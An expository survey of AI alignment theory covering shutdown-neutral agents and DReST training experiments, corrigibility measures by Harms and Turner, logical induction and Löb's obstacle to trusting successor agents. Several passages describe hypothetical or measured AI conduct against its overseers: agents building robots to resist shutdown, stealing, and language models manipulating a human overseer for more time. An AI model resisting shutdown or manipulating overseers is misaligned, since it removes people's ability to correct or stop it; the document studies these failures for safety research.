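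Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the agent's trajectory has length l. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent waits. The sum is like an expected utility without the probabilities of the lengths. The agent acts as if nothing it did could affect when people shut it down, but it can still make long-term investments.

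This can make the agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by honest work or $2 by stealing. After working, it has a 99% chance of staying on and earning another $100, but after stealing, only a 1% chance. Working is worth about $100 to the user on average, and stealing about $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in an extra dollar whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and train it to care about not stealing.

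Thorstad compares such reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money. He calls the loss of performance a high safety tax. The theft example supports him, though the loss may be worth accepting if the alternative is an agent that people can't turn off.

Neutral agents also manage the news, like the 2015 agent that built an arm to press its button after an unlucky coin toss. Suppose an agent will have earned $2 before it can be shut down, and a lucky toss will let it earn another $3 if it is still running. After an unlucky toss it will earn nothing more but will certainly stay on for the extra time. After a lucky toss, people will shut it down early four times out of five. Its expected earnings, given that it stays on, are

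(0.5 · 2 + 0.1 · 5) / 0.6 = 2.50.

The agent can build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only after a lucky toss, so that people succeed in shutting the agent down early only one time in five. The same figure then rises to

(0.5 · 2 + 0.4 · 5) / 0.9 = 3.33.

If shutdown comes early, the agent earns $2 either way, so it builds the robot if building is free. Thornley shows that the agent won't pay $1 to build it, but by the same calculation it would pay up to about 42 cents. He expects few problems in practice, because the agent has no reason to pay for resistance once the coin has landed. It would have to commit in advance to resisting, and it would do so in the cheapest way rather than pay extra to hide it. Still, giving up completeness hasn't removed this flaw, because u(X | l) is a conditional expectation, like the correction term in the 2015 model.

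### Training for random lengths

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and his co-authors use a scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent goes through the same small grid many times, collecting coins. In each run it can press a button that delays its shutdown, but it can't remember earlier runs. In run i, a coin of value c earns the reward

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

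Here m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen. Dividing by m keeps valuable coins that are available only in a long run from making that run more rewarding. There are k possible lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths in all nine runs so far. A perfect long run would now earn 0.9^4.5 = 0.62, and a perfect short one 0.9^−4.5 = 1.61. Alternating would earn the agent more, but without a memory of earlier runs it can only choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried the scheme on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They also proved that, in any series of more than one run, every optimal policy makes all lengths equally likely and collects as much as possible at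 each.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) examined whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested the networks on 200 grids with new designs. A later version of the paper adds two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts like the policy memo example and tested on 500 prompts about other kinds of tasks.

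In the results below, neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths with equal probability. Usefulness is the share of the available coins or points that the agent gets, given the length it has chosen. The comparison agents in the grids received ordinary rewards for coins, and the comparison language models had no DReST training.

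| | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The ordinary grid agents did better on the training grids but worse on the new ones, perhaps because choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting. Usefulness has a narrow meaning here. Thorstad points out that a perfectly neutral and useful agent presses the delay button half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect by always pressing it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness.

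A further test measured whether the language models would accept lower scores to influence their shutdown, although their training had involved no uncertain options. In one prompt, a model is writing a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, in which case the speech scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, in which case the speech scores 9. It can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but the work lowers both scores by one point. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximized its expected score would do it, while a neutral model wouldn't.

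Across 500 such prompts, the average probability that Qwen would influence its shutdown was 0.62 before DReST training and 0.30 after. For Llama, the average fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, each model was more likely than not to influence shutdown on more than half the prompts. After training, this was true on fewer than 1%. Qwen's answers also changed sensibly when the researchers altered the costs. Llama overgeneralized and became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the rate at which the model influenced a human overseer to get more time fell from 91% to 47%.

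The models seem to have learned something more general than the task they trained on. But Neutrality requires that the probability of trying to influence shutdown be zero whenever doing so requires a sacrifice. The experiments also used multiple-choice questions about an imagined shutdown, so they don't show how a capable agent would behave if it had a real opportunity to resist.

### Completed preferences and new agents

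An agent with preferential gaps might complete its preferences to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley replies that it can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but designers only need to know that an agent can do it. He also shows that the agent's preferences are already complete over the options it will face in deployment, provided each option leaves some chance of every trajectory length. The gaps matter during training, when the agent chooses directly between trajectories of different lengths.

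A neutral agent could also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for it to make another agent is to copy itself, and its copies would be neutral too. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to run a training process, and it would have the same difficulty people have in getting a new agent to want the right things. It also wouldn't put effort into hiding the attempt, so people should be able to notice.

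This is more convincing for copies than for simple machinery. In the 2015 paper's construction site example, an agent that cares only about the project does better at every length by leaving out the code that stops the machines, so Neutrality favours leaving it out. The agent would make the machines stoppable only if some other part of its goal gave it a reason to.

### An agent that cares only about being correctable

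Harms thinks the 2015 attempt went wrong partly because it divided corrigibility into separate requirements. He compares this to growing an animal's organs one by one and stitching them together. In 2024 he proposed Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST, in which designers train an agent to care only about being corrigible to a particular person, the principal. The agent does a task only because the principal asks it to, so it has no independent goal that a correction could threaten. Roughly, the agent tries to give the principal the power to fix its flaws and mistakes, and avoids creating problems that the principal didn't foresee.

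To make this precise, Harms first defines the principal's power in a particular situation:

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

- v is the principal's values, which assign a number to each outcome.
- v′ is another set of values, drawn at random from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones.
- d is the outcome if the principal acts on v, but everything else that could reveal their values, such as body language, reflects v′.
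- d′ is the outcome if the principal's action reflects v′ as well.

Power therefore measures how much the principal gains by acting on their own values rather than on random ones. In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other foods 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. She then gets pizza with probability 0.645 and each other food with probability 0.1775, so

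E[v(d)] = 0.645 · 80 + 0.1775 · 10 + 0.1775 · (−50) = 44.5.

If she ordered according to random values, each food would be equally likely and the average would be 13.3. Her power is about 31. If servants always bring what she orders, her power rises to about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her favourite food from her body language, her power falls to 0, even though she always gets pizza. This fits the intuition that someone whose decisions make no difference has no power, however well others treat them.

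Harms then averages power over possible values and situations. The agent's score for a policy π is

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) · sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

Empowerment is how much more power the principal has than under π₀, the policy in which the agent does nothing. The other factor is 1 if the agent leaves the principal's likely values as they would have been under π₀, and approaches 0 as the agent changes them. Without this factor, the agent could increase the principal's power by brainwashing them. Harms admitted that the factor is too strict, since an agent would lose points for teaching the principal philosophy if the lessons changed what they valued.

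In the shutdown problem of 2015, an agent that maximizes Harms's score doesn't shut down with its first action, even if it knows the principal wants it to, because then it couldn't respond to any other instruction. It helps the principal express what they want, waits for the order to shut down, and then obeys. This is closer to the original idea of corrigibility than indifference is, because the agent has a reason to keep communication open. But the agent does no useful work before the order. Harms added more steps so that the principal could first ask for paperclips, but averaging over all the steps gave an early order as much weight as a later one that cancelled it. The agent might also refuse to shut down in case the principal needed it later. Harms suggested giving most weight to the present, but didn't work out the details.

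### The minus sign

In 2025 Harms published several flaws in his own proposal, of which the most serious concerns the minus sign in the definition of power. The agent can increase the difference by making d′ worse as well as by making d better. Suppose there are only two kinds of queen, equally common, one who wants pizza and one who wants cake. Each gives her favourite 1 and the other food 0, and both give a burnt dinner −10. A servant can see the queen's order and her body language. The table compares two servants:

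| | Order and body language agree | Order and body language differ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient servant | Brings the order | Brings the order | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Perverse servant | Burns the dinner | Brings the order | −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5 |

For the perverse servant, d is the ordered food half the time and a burnt dinner otherwise, which averages −4.5, while d′ is always a burnt dinner, because there the order and the body language both reflect v′. The perverse servant therefore scores much higher than the obedient one. A real queen's order usually matches her body language, so she would usually get a burnt dinner.

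Harms applied this to an AI system powerful enough to arrange the world as it likes. He found that it would score highest on his measure by obeying people only when their actions didn't match their values, and otherwise making the universe as bad as possible by the widest range of values. Removing the negative term avoids this, but then an ambiguous instruction might lead the agent to gather power on the principal's behalf until the meaning became clear. Harms decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. He still thinks corrigibility is the best goal to aim for, though he has become less optimistic that people could correct a nearly corrigible agent step by step. The mistake does not refute the informal idea that he had intended the formula to capture. None of the other researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed the problem, although few had examined the mathematics closely.

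### How much a person can change the agent's policy

Alexander Turner, whose theorems on power concerned agents rather than people, worked out another measure in 2020. It asks how much a person can change the AI system's policy, and takes the form

max I(π^H at time t; π^AI at a later time n).

I is mutual information, here the number of bits that knowing the human's present policy reveals about the AI system's later policy, given the current situation and the AI system's current policy. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the human could think of and follow.

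Suppose a person at a terminal can leave the AI system's policy alone or install any of three others. Four human policies then lead to four different AI policies, so the measure is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The measure falls to 0 if the AI system disables the terminal, or if it manipulates the person so thoroughly that they install the same policy whatever they intended. Honest persuasion doesn't reduce the measure, as long as the person could have decided to ignore the arguments.

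Turner never offered this measure as a solution to the shutdown problem, and he warned against letting a capable AI system maximize it. A system that always adopted the opposite of the requested policy would still score the full 2 bits, because each request would lead to a different policy. So would a system that killed the person just before making the change they asked for.

Such cases suggest that Thornley, Harms and Turner have defined different properties. The system that does the opposite of what people request scores well on Turner's measure but badly on Harms's, because people who ask for what they want get something worse. A servant that obeys every order gives Queen Alice a great deal of power in Harms's sense, but it scores 0 on Turner's measure if nobody can change its policy. A neutral agent that cares only about paperclips could satisfy Thornley's conditions while ignoring every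 instruction except shutdown. Harms believes that the parts of corrigibility depend on one another and belong to a single property, but no formula yet connects them.

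## Logical uncertainty: how a list of wishes became one criterion

The agents in the shutdown models can work out the expected utility of anything they might do. Real reasoners run out of time before they can do this, and probability theory does not account for the ignorance that results. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons why someone might not know what a computer will output. The input may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw. Or they may know the program and the input but not have worked out the result, for example when the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Thinking alone can resolve the second kind of doubt, called logical uncertainty, but not the first. Researchers looked for a theory of logical uncertainty for more than sixty years.

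### Why an ideal reasoner knows every theorem

If A implies B, then by the laws of probability B is at least as likely as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An ideal reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true of every other theorem, however hard it is to prove, and this is called the problem of logical omniscience.

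The Dutch book argument makes the problem worse. Anyone who has calculated the digit can take money from someone who hasn't, so a reasoner safe from every possible bookmaker must already know every logical fact. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this point in 1990 and concluded that the standard was too strong.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no computer could meet the standard for arithmetic, even with unlimited time. Suppose a program could calculate, to any precision, probabilities that give every theorem 1 and add up correctly for incompatible sentences. A computer could then add each sentence of arithmetic or its negation to a list, one at a time, always keeping the probability of the whole list above zero. The finished list would be consistent and settle every question in arithmetic, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that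 no program can produce such a list.

People reason about mathematics without knowing every logical consequence of their beliefs. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2). A theory of logical uncertainty should explain how much such a result ought to raise someone's confidence.

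### Sixty years of wishes

I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested another and also wanted to weaken the Dutch book test. One way to relax the rules is to require a reasoner to respect an implication only after proving it. But this rule gives no guidance on what to believe before the proof, when probabilities would be useful.

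In 1964 Haim Gaifman described what a reasoner's beliefs should look like after unlimited thought. They give theorems probability 1 and contradictions probability 0, and the probability that either of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. Such beliefs amount to a probability distribution over the consistent ways of making every sentence true or false. In 2012 Abram Demski found a distribution of this kind that a computer can approximate. His method builds a random theory by drawing sentences one after another and skipping any that contradict the earlier ones. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version that draws programs instead of sentences. Marcus Hutter and three co-authors defined another attractive distribution in 2013, but no program can approximate it.

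Reaching the right beliefs eventually isn't much of an achievement. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 until someone proved it and then switch to 1. It would end up certain of every theorem without ever having made a useful guess. Researchers therefore added wishes about what a reasoner should believe in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen desiderata, of which these thirteen matter most here:

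| Desideratum | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Computability | A program can calculate the probabilities and keep refining them. |
| Coherence in the limit | The beliefs approach a logically consistent state. |
| Approximate coherence | If two statements clearly can't both be true, their probabilities sum to at most 1, even before the reasoner can settle either. |
| Statistical patterns | Without better information, a far-off digit of pi is a 7 with probability about 10%. |
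| Calibration | About 80% of the claims that get a probability of 80% are true. |
| Non-dogmatism | No statement gets probability 0 or 1 without a proof. |
| Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate. |
| Inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. |
| Gaifman inductivity | As the reasoner sees all the instances of a universal statement, it approaches certainty that the statement is true. |
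| Efficiency | The method is fast enough to use. |
| Decision rationality | The reasoner thinks about the questions that matter for its decision, and no longer than necessary. |
| Counterpossible questions | The reasoner gives sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false. |
| Old evidence | A new theory gets credit for explaining facts that people already knew. |

### Two wishes too many

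No reasoner can satisfy the whole list. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Will Sawin and Demski discovered one of the conflicts at a workshop in July 2013. It concerns two types of statement. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is a Π₁ statement, a universal statement whose instances a computer can check one by one. "For every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2" is a Π₂ statement. Each instance is true only if an example exists, and a failed search never proves that there isn't one.

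It seems that a reasoner should approach certainty about a true Π₁ statement as it sees more and more instances. Sawin and Demski proved that if a program approaches certainty about every true Π₁ statement and meets some mild consistency conditions, it will give arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit to some short, true Π₂ statements.

A sentence about the reasoner itself shows why. Let χ be the Π₂ statement "the reasoner's probability for χ falls below 1% on infinitely many days". Suppose χ is false. Then from some day onwards, the probability of χ is always at least 1%. This is a true Π₁ statement, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. Because it implies that χ is false, the probability of χ must approach 0, which contradicts its staying at or above 1%. Therefore χ is true, and its probability keeps falling below 1%. Any smaller positive threshold gives a true sentence whose probability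 keeps falling below that threshold.

The conflict is therefore between computability, Gaifman inductivity, non-dogmatism and a weak kind of coherence. With full coherence in the limit, the conflict arises without non-dogmatism. Mercier and colleagues prove that if a coherent reasoner's probability for "some number has this property" is always the limit of its probabilities for "some number up to n has it", the reasoner gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The argument starts with statements that a search can confirm, which are provable when true and so get probability 1. If every instance of a universal statement has probability 1, the statement itself must too. Repeating these steps covers sentences with any number of "every"s and "some"s. A formula of arithmetic can describe anything that a program approximates in the limit, but by a theorem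 of Alfred Tarski, no such formula picks out exactly the true sentences, so no program can approximate these beliefs in the limit.

The wishes could not all be satisfied together, so Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman inductivity. Non-dogmatism, taken literally, already rules it out, because Gödel showed that some true universal statements have no proof.

### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues started from a weaker form of the Dutch book test instead of trying to satisfy the other wishes one by one. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence probability 0.75 on some day, anyone can buy or sell its shares that day for 75 cents.

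A theorem prover adds new theorems to a public list every day. Traders bet against the reasoner. On day n, each trader submits a rule that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. The time a trader takes to produce this rule can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, so it can compute for longer each day, but not without limit.

The definition of a successful trader has to cover shares whose value nobody knows yet. On each day, a labelling of sentences as true or false is allowed if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems on the list so far. Each allowed labelling gives a possible total value for the trader's cash and shares. A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

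For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The theorem prover lists the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it could lose. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ on its own. A trader who doesn't know what either sentence means can still buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling.

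A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Unlike the usual Dutch book test, this condition, called the logical induction criterion, excludes traders who need too much computing time and allows limited losses to the others.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because traders can respond to today's prices, and the prices have to allow for those responses. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price.

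Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so in effect a trader can't distinguish prices with perfect precision. For example, a trader might order 1 − 2p shares when the price is p dollars, which means it buys 0.2 shares at 40 cents, sells 0.2 at 60 cents and does nothing at 50 cents.

To find the day's prices, suppose one adjusts each price by the number of shares ordered and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

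new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)).

For the trader above, this gives p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − p, which leaves the price unchanged only at 50 cents. With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays unchanged, because the adjustment is continuous and prices can't leave the range from 0 to 1. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it for $1, or sells it for nothing, so it can't make a profit whichever sentences are true. A computer can search for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

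This deals with one trader, but the market has to withstand infinitely many. The construction combines them into a single trading firm:

- It lists every efficient trader by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit.
- It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy reduces its trades whenever it might otherwise lose more than its budget.
- It multiplies the trades of the copy of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and adds everything together. The copies can then lose at most $2 in total, since Σ b · 2^(−k−b) = 2.

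Suppose an efficient trader could exploit the market. One of its copies would have a large enough budget never to reduce its trades, so that copy's profits would grow without limit, even after being multiplied by a fixed fraction. The other copies could lose at most $2 in total, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the computer sets each day's prices to keep the firm's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

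### Pricing a digit of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence of sentences, one for each day, each stating that a particular digit of pi is a 7. The digits have to be very far out, because an efficient trader has enough time on day n to calculate the nth digit. The sentence for day n is therefore about the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that traders soon can't calculate the digit in time.

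Suppose the market prices each new sentence at 0.50. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells ten shares receives $5 and eventually pays out about $1. The average gain per share is

0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The trader can repeat this for as long as the price stays too high. At a price of 0.12, it still gains two cents a share on average, which also adds up without limit. If the price falls below 0.10, it can profit by buying instead. The prices of new sentences must therefore approach 0.10.

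A trader that sold a share every day could face an ever larger possible loss, because each digit might be a 7 until the theorem prover settles it. The trader in the proof therefore waits for one share to be settled before it sells another. If proofs take longer and longer to arrive, it trades more and more rarely, but it has unlimited time, so its profits still grow without bound.

The result also assumes that no efficient rule, including one based on the market's own prices, can select digits among which 7s are more or less common than usual. If such a rule existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect the difference. Once the theorem prover settles whether a particular digit is a 7, the price of the sentence saying that it is moves to 0 or 1.

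### What followed from one criterion

The construction is designed to meet only two of the seventeen desiderata, computability and inexploitability. Ten more follow, including coherence in the limit, approximate coherence, non-dogmatism and a form of self-trust. This confirms the old hope that a reasoner whom nobody can exploit in practice would also reason well in other ways. It also gives the list some unity, even though the ten came from different people over several decades.

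Many of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the property being proved failed. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If exactly one of "A", "B" and "C" must be true but their prices add up to 90 cents, a trader can buy one share of each and gain 10 cents. For non-dogmatism, the trader starts with $1 and spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls to 50 cents, another 25 cents when it falls to 25, and so on. If the price of a sentence that nobody can refute fell towards 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. The sentence might still be true, so the possible value of those shares would have no limit.

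A logical inductor can learn a pattern long before a theorem prover confirms the individual cases. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but arithmetic can't prove this in general. Running the program proves it for any particular input, but may take an enormous amount of time. A logical inductor learns to give "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" a probability close to 1 by day n, even if the theorem prover won't confirm it for another million days. It also learns that the probabilities of the three possible outputs should add up to 1, although it may not know which output is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could reasonably trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved claim after checking enough of the earlier ones.

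The theorem guarantees calibration only with qualifications. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each group are all true if a particular far-off digit of pi, different for each group, is even, and all false if it is odd. A probability of 50% is right for each sentence. But each group is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, so nearly all the sentences so far are true after a true group and false after a false one. If the share of true sentences settles down, the theorem guarantees that it matches the stated probability. If it doesn't, the two still come close again and again, but they may be far apart in between.

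The desiderata on efficiency and decision rationality also remain unmet. A logical inductor can't direct its computation toward one chosen question. A later theory of bounded rational inductive agents does apply a test similar to the logical induction criterion to decisions. It isn't clear how far logical inductors satisfy the desiderata about old evidence and counterpossible questions. A mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might have mentioned unusual elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, strict logic allows any answer. A logical inductor may give sensible answers to such questions before it sees a proof, but no theorem guarantees this.

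### Good reasoning now, or in the limit

Formalization also changed what counts as good reasoning. Savage, Hacking and others wanted to know what a limited person should believe now. The logical induction criterion instead describes an endless sequence of beliefs and does not constrain the beliefs on any particular day. A logical inductor could assign probability 0 to every statement on day 23 and still satisfy the criterion. The same is true for any finite number of days, so the criterion does not constrain what a person believes over a lifetime.

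Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a date by which its price becomes reasonable. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any price level below $1, and calculate a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. To find out whether a sentence is provable, one could search for a proof while checking its price against the days calculated for levels closer and closer to $1. If the sentence has no proof, non-dogmatism keeps its price from approaching $1, so the price would eventually be below one of these levels after the calculated day. This procedure would decide for every sentence whether it has a proof, which no program can do.

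They also acknowledge that their algorithm is extremely slow and finds its "theories" by trying every efficient way of detecting patterns. They hope it will be useful as Solomonoff's theory of prediction has been. Nobody can run that theory either, but machine learning commonly uses its basic idea of rewarding accurate predictors and penalizing complicated ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. One of its examples is an agent that, while still looking for a proof, estimates whether another program will cooperate.

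Mercier and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on limits, although they are criticizing a different kind of probability function, which a program can only approximate. Nobody knows at any finite stage how close the approximation is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They write that "for finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know something about how quickly errors shrink, and sensible scientists don't trust the results otherwise. A logical inductor's final beliefs are also a function that a program can only approximate. Its daily beliefs are more useful, since a program can calculate them and they anticipate proofs, but they have no known error bounds either. The objection therefore seems right as a criticism of logical induction as practical advice, but it is weaker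 against the claim that inexploitability explains the other desiderata.

Another complaint is that it is hard to see how individual beliefs change in the market. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), that the mechanism is "not very transparent" and that a more principled account of single updates may be possible. The natural candidate is to treat each new proof as evidence and update by Bayes' theorem.

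*All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes an obstacle to this. Suppose a reasoner starts with A and many other sentences at 50% each, all independent. Learning that A implies B excludes the case where A is true and B is false. Of the four equally likely cases, three remain, and A is true in only one of them, so its probability falls to 1/3. If A also implies C, it falls to 1/5, and after k such implications it is

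1/(2ᵏ + 1).

Someone who chooses which true implications to prove can therefore push the reasoner's probability for A as low as they like, or as high as they like by proving that many other sentences imply A. *An Untrollable Mathematician* avoids this with a prior based on drawing true sentences at random, one after another. As long as a sentence remains unsettled, it might be drawn next, so its probability never falls below a fixed minimum, whatever order the proofs come in, though that minimum may be very small for a complicated sentence. The probabilities also converge.

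### Estimates from arguments instead of bets

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, starts from the same intuition that one can have good reasons for a mathematical belief without a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) tries to formalize the reasons themselves. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated unless they know of a connection. Terence Tao has used such reasoning to explain why we should expect the ABC conjecture in number theory to be true. These arguments are often persuasive and accurate, but unlike proofs, they had no formal standard for checking them. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of such arguments, and return a best guess that further arguments could revise.

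A small logical circuit shows how this could work. Let a, b and c be independent fair coin tosses, and suppose the circuit outputs 1 if

(a or b) and (b or c).

Each bracket is true with probability 3/4, so presuming that the brackets are independent gives an estimate of 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16. Someone then points out that both brackets contain b, which makes them true together more often than if they were independent. Their covariance is 1/16, and adding it to the estimate gives the exact answer, 5/8. For larger circuits, an appendix to the 2022 paper generalizes the correction with joint cumulants, which extend covariance to more than two variables.

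For a far-off digit of pi, such an estimator might also give 10%, but for a different reason. A logical inductor reaches 10% because traders would profit from any other price over a long series of similar sentences. A heuristic estimator could give 10% for the first digit it ever considered, if none of its arguments favoured one digit over another. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* calls the first kind of reasoning inductive and the second deductive, and suggests that heuristic arguments may capture why a statement is true, which a record of successful bets doesn't do.

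A logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader, whereas in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) the estimate only has to look reasonable given the particular arguments someone has supplied. This makes it easier to ask for a good estimate now, but the estimate depends on who chooses the arguments. The 2022 paper gives examples in which cherry-picked arguments prevent an estimator from reaching reasonable estimates in any finite time. Selected proofs cause a similar problem, but here the arguments needn't prove anything.

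There is a separate list of wishes for heuristic estimators. One is linearity: the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. Another is respect for proofs: an estimate should agree with anything the supplied arguments prove. The law in the title of the 2024 paper is a rule from ordinary probability theory that today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates one expects to make later. Logical inductors obey a version of this rule in the limit. The 2022 paper gives a simple definition of a heuristic estimator, but leaves open how to formalize as many intuitively valid arguments as possible and how to find better estimators for circuits.

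## Trusting a successor: the obstacle from Löb's theorem

An agent that improves itself has to hand its decisions to another program, which a logical inductor never has to do. If the agent cares about a goal, it will want its replacement to share that goal, and it will want good grounds for believing so before it switches over. The obvious grounds are that the new program, like the old one, acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, so whatever it does will be safe. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to formalize this argument in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), they found that a consistent agent can't conclude that the new program's actions are safe just because the program will have proved them safe.

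### A parent that acts only on proof

In a simplified version of their model, an agent reasons in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It performs an action b only if T proves b → G, meaning "if I do b, the goal G will be achieved". Its successor uses the same theory and rule.

A parent that could list and check everything its successor would do would gain little by building a cleverer one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want the parent to approve the successor based on general facts about how it reasons, without predicting its actions. This is the 2014 agenda's "Vingean reflection", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If it worked, the same design could repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor, which is why such agents are called "tiling agents".

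Write □P for "T proves P". From the successor's design, the parent can show

successor does b → □(b → G).

To approve the successor, it has to get from there to

successor does b → (b → G).

The missing step is □(b → G) → (b → G), which means that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. Anyone who uses T presumably believes this, but T may not be able to prove it.

### Why the link is missing

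Martin Löb answered the question in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability:

L ↔ (□L → P).

Arithmetic can express such sentences because it can encode sentences and proofs as numbers. The rest takes four steps:

1. If T proves L, then it proves □L → P. It can also check its own proof of L, so it proves □L, and therefore P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
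2. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Together with the first step, this gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is what L asserts, so T proves L.
4. T can check that proof, so it proves □L, and by step 2 it proves P.

If P is a contradiction, Löb's theorem implies that a theory able to prove its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

This means that T supplies the missing link for an action only if T also proves directly that the action is safe. General trust would require the link for every sentence, and then T would prove every sentence, including the false ones. The problem arises even if the successor has no flaws and is an exact copy of the parent. An agent that leaves itself running until tomorrow also has a successor, its later self, whose actions it may be unable to foresee.

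### Weaker theories and a countdown

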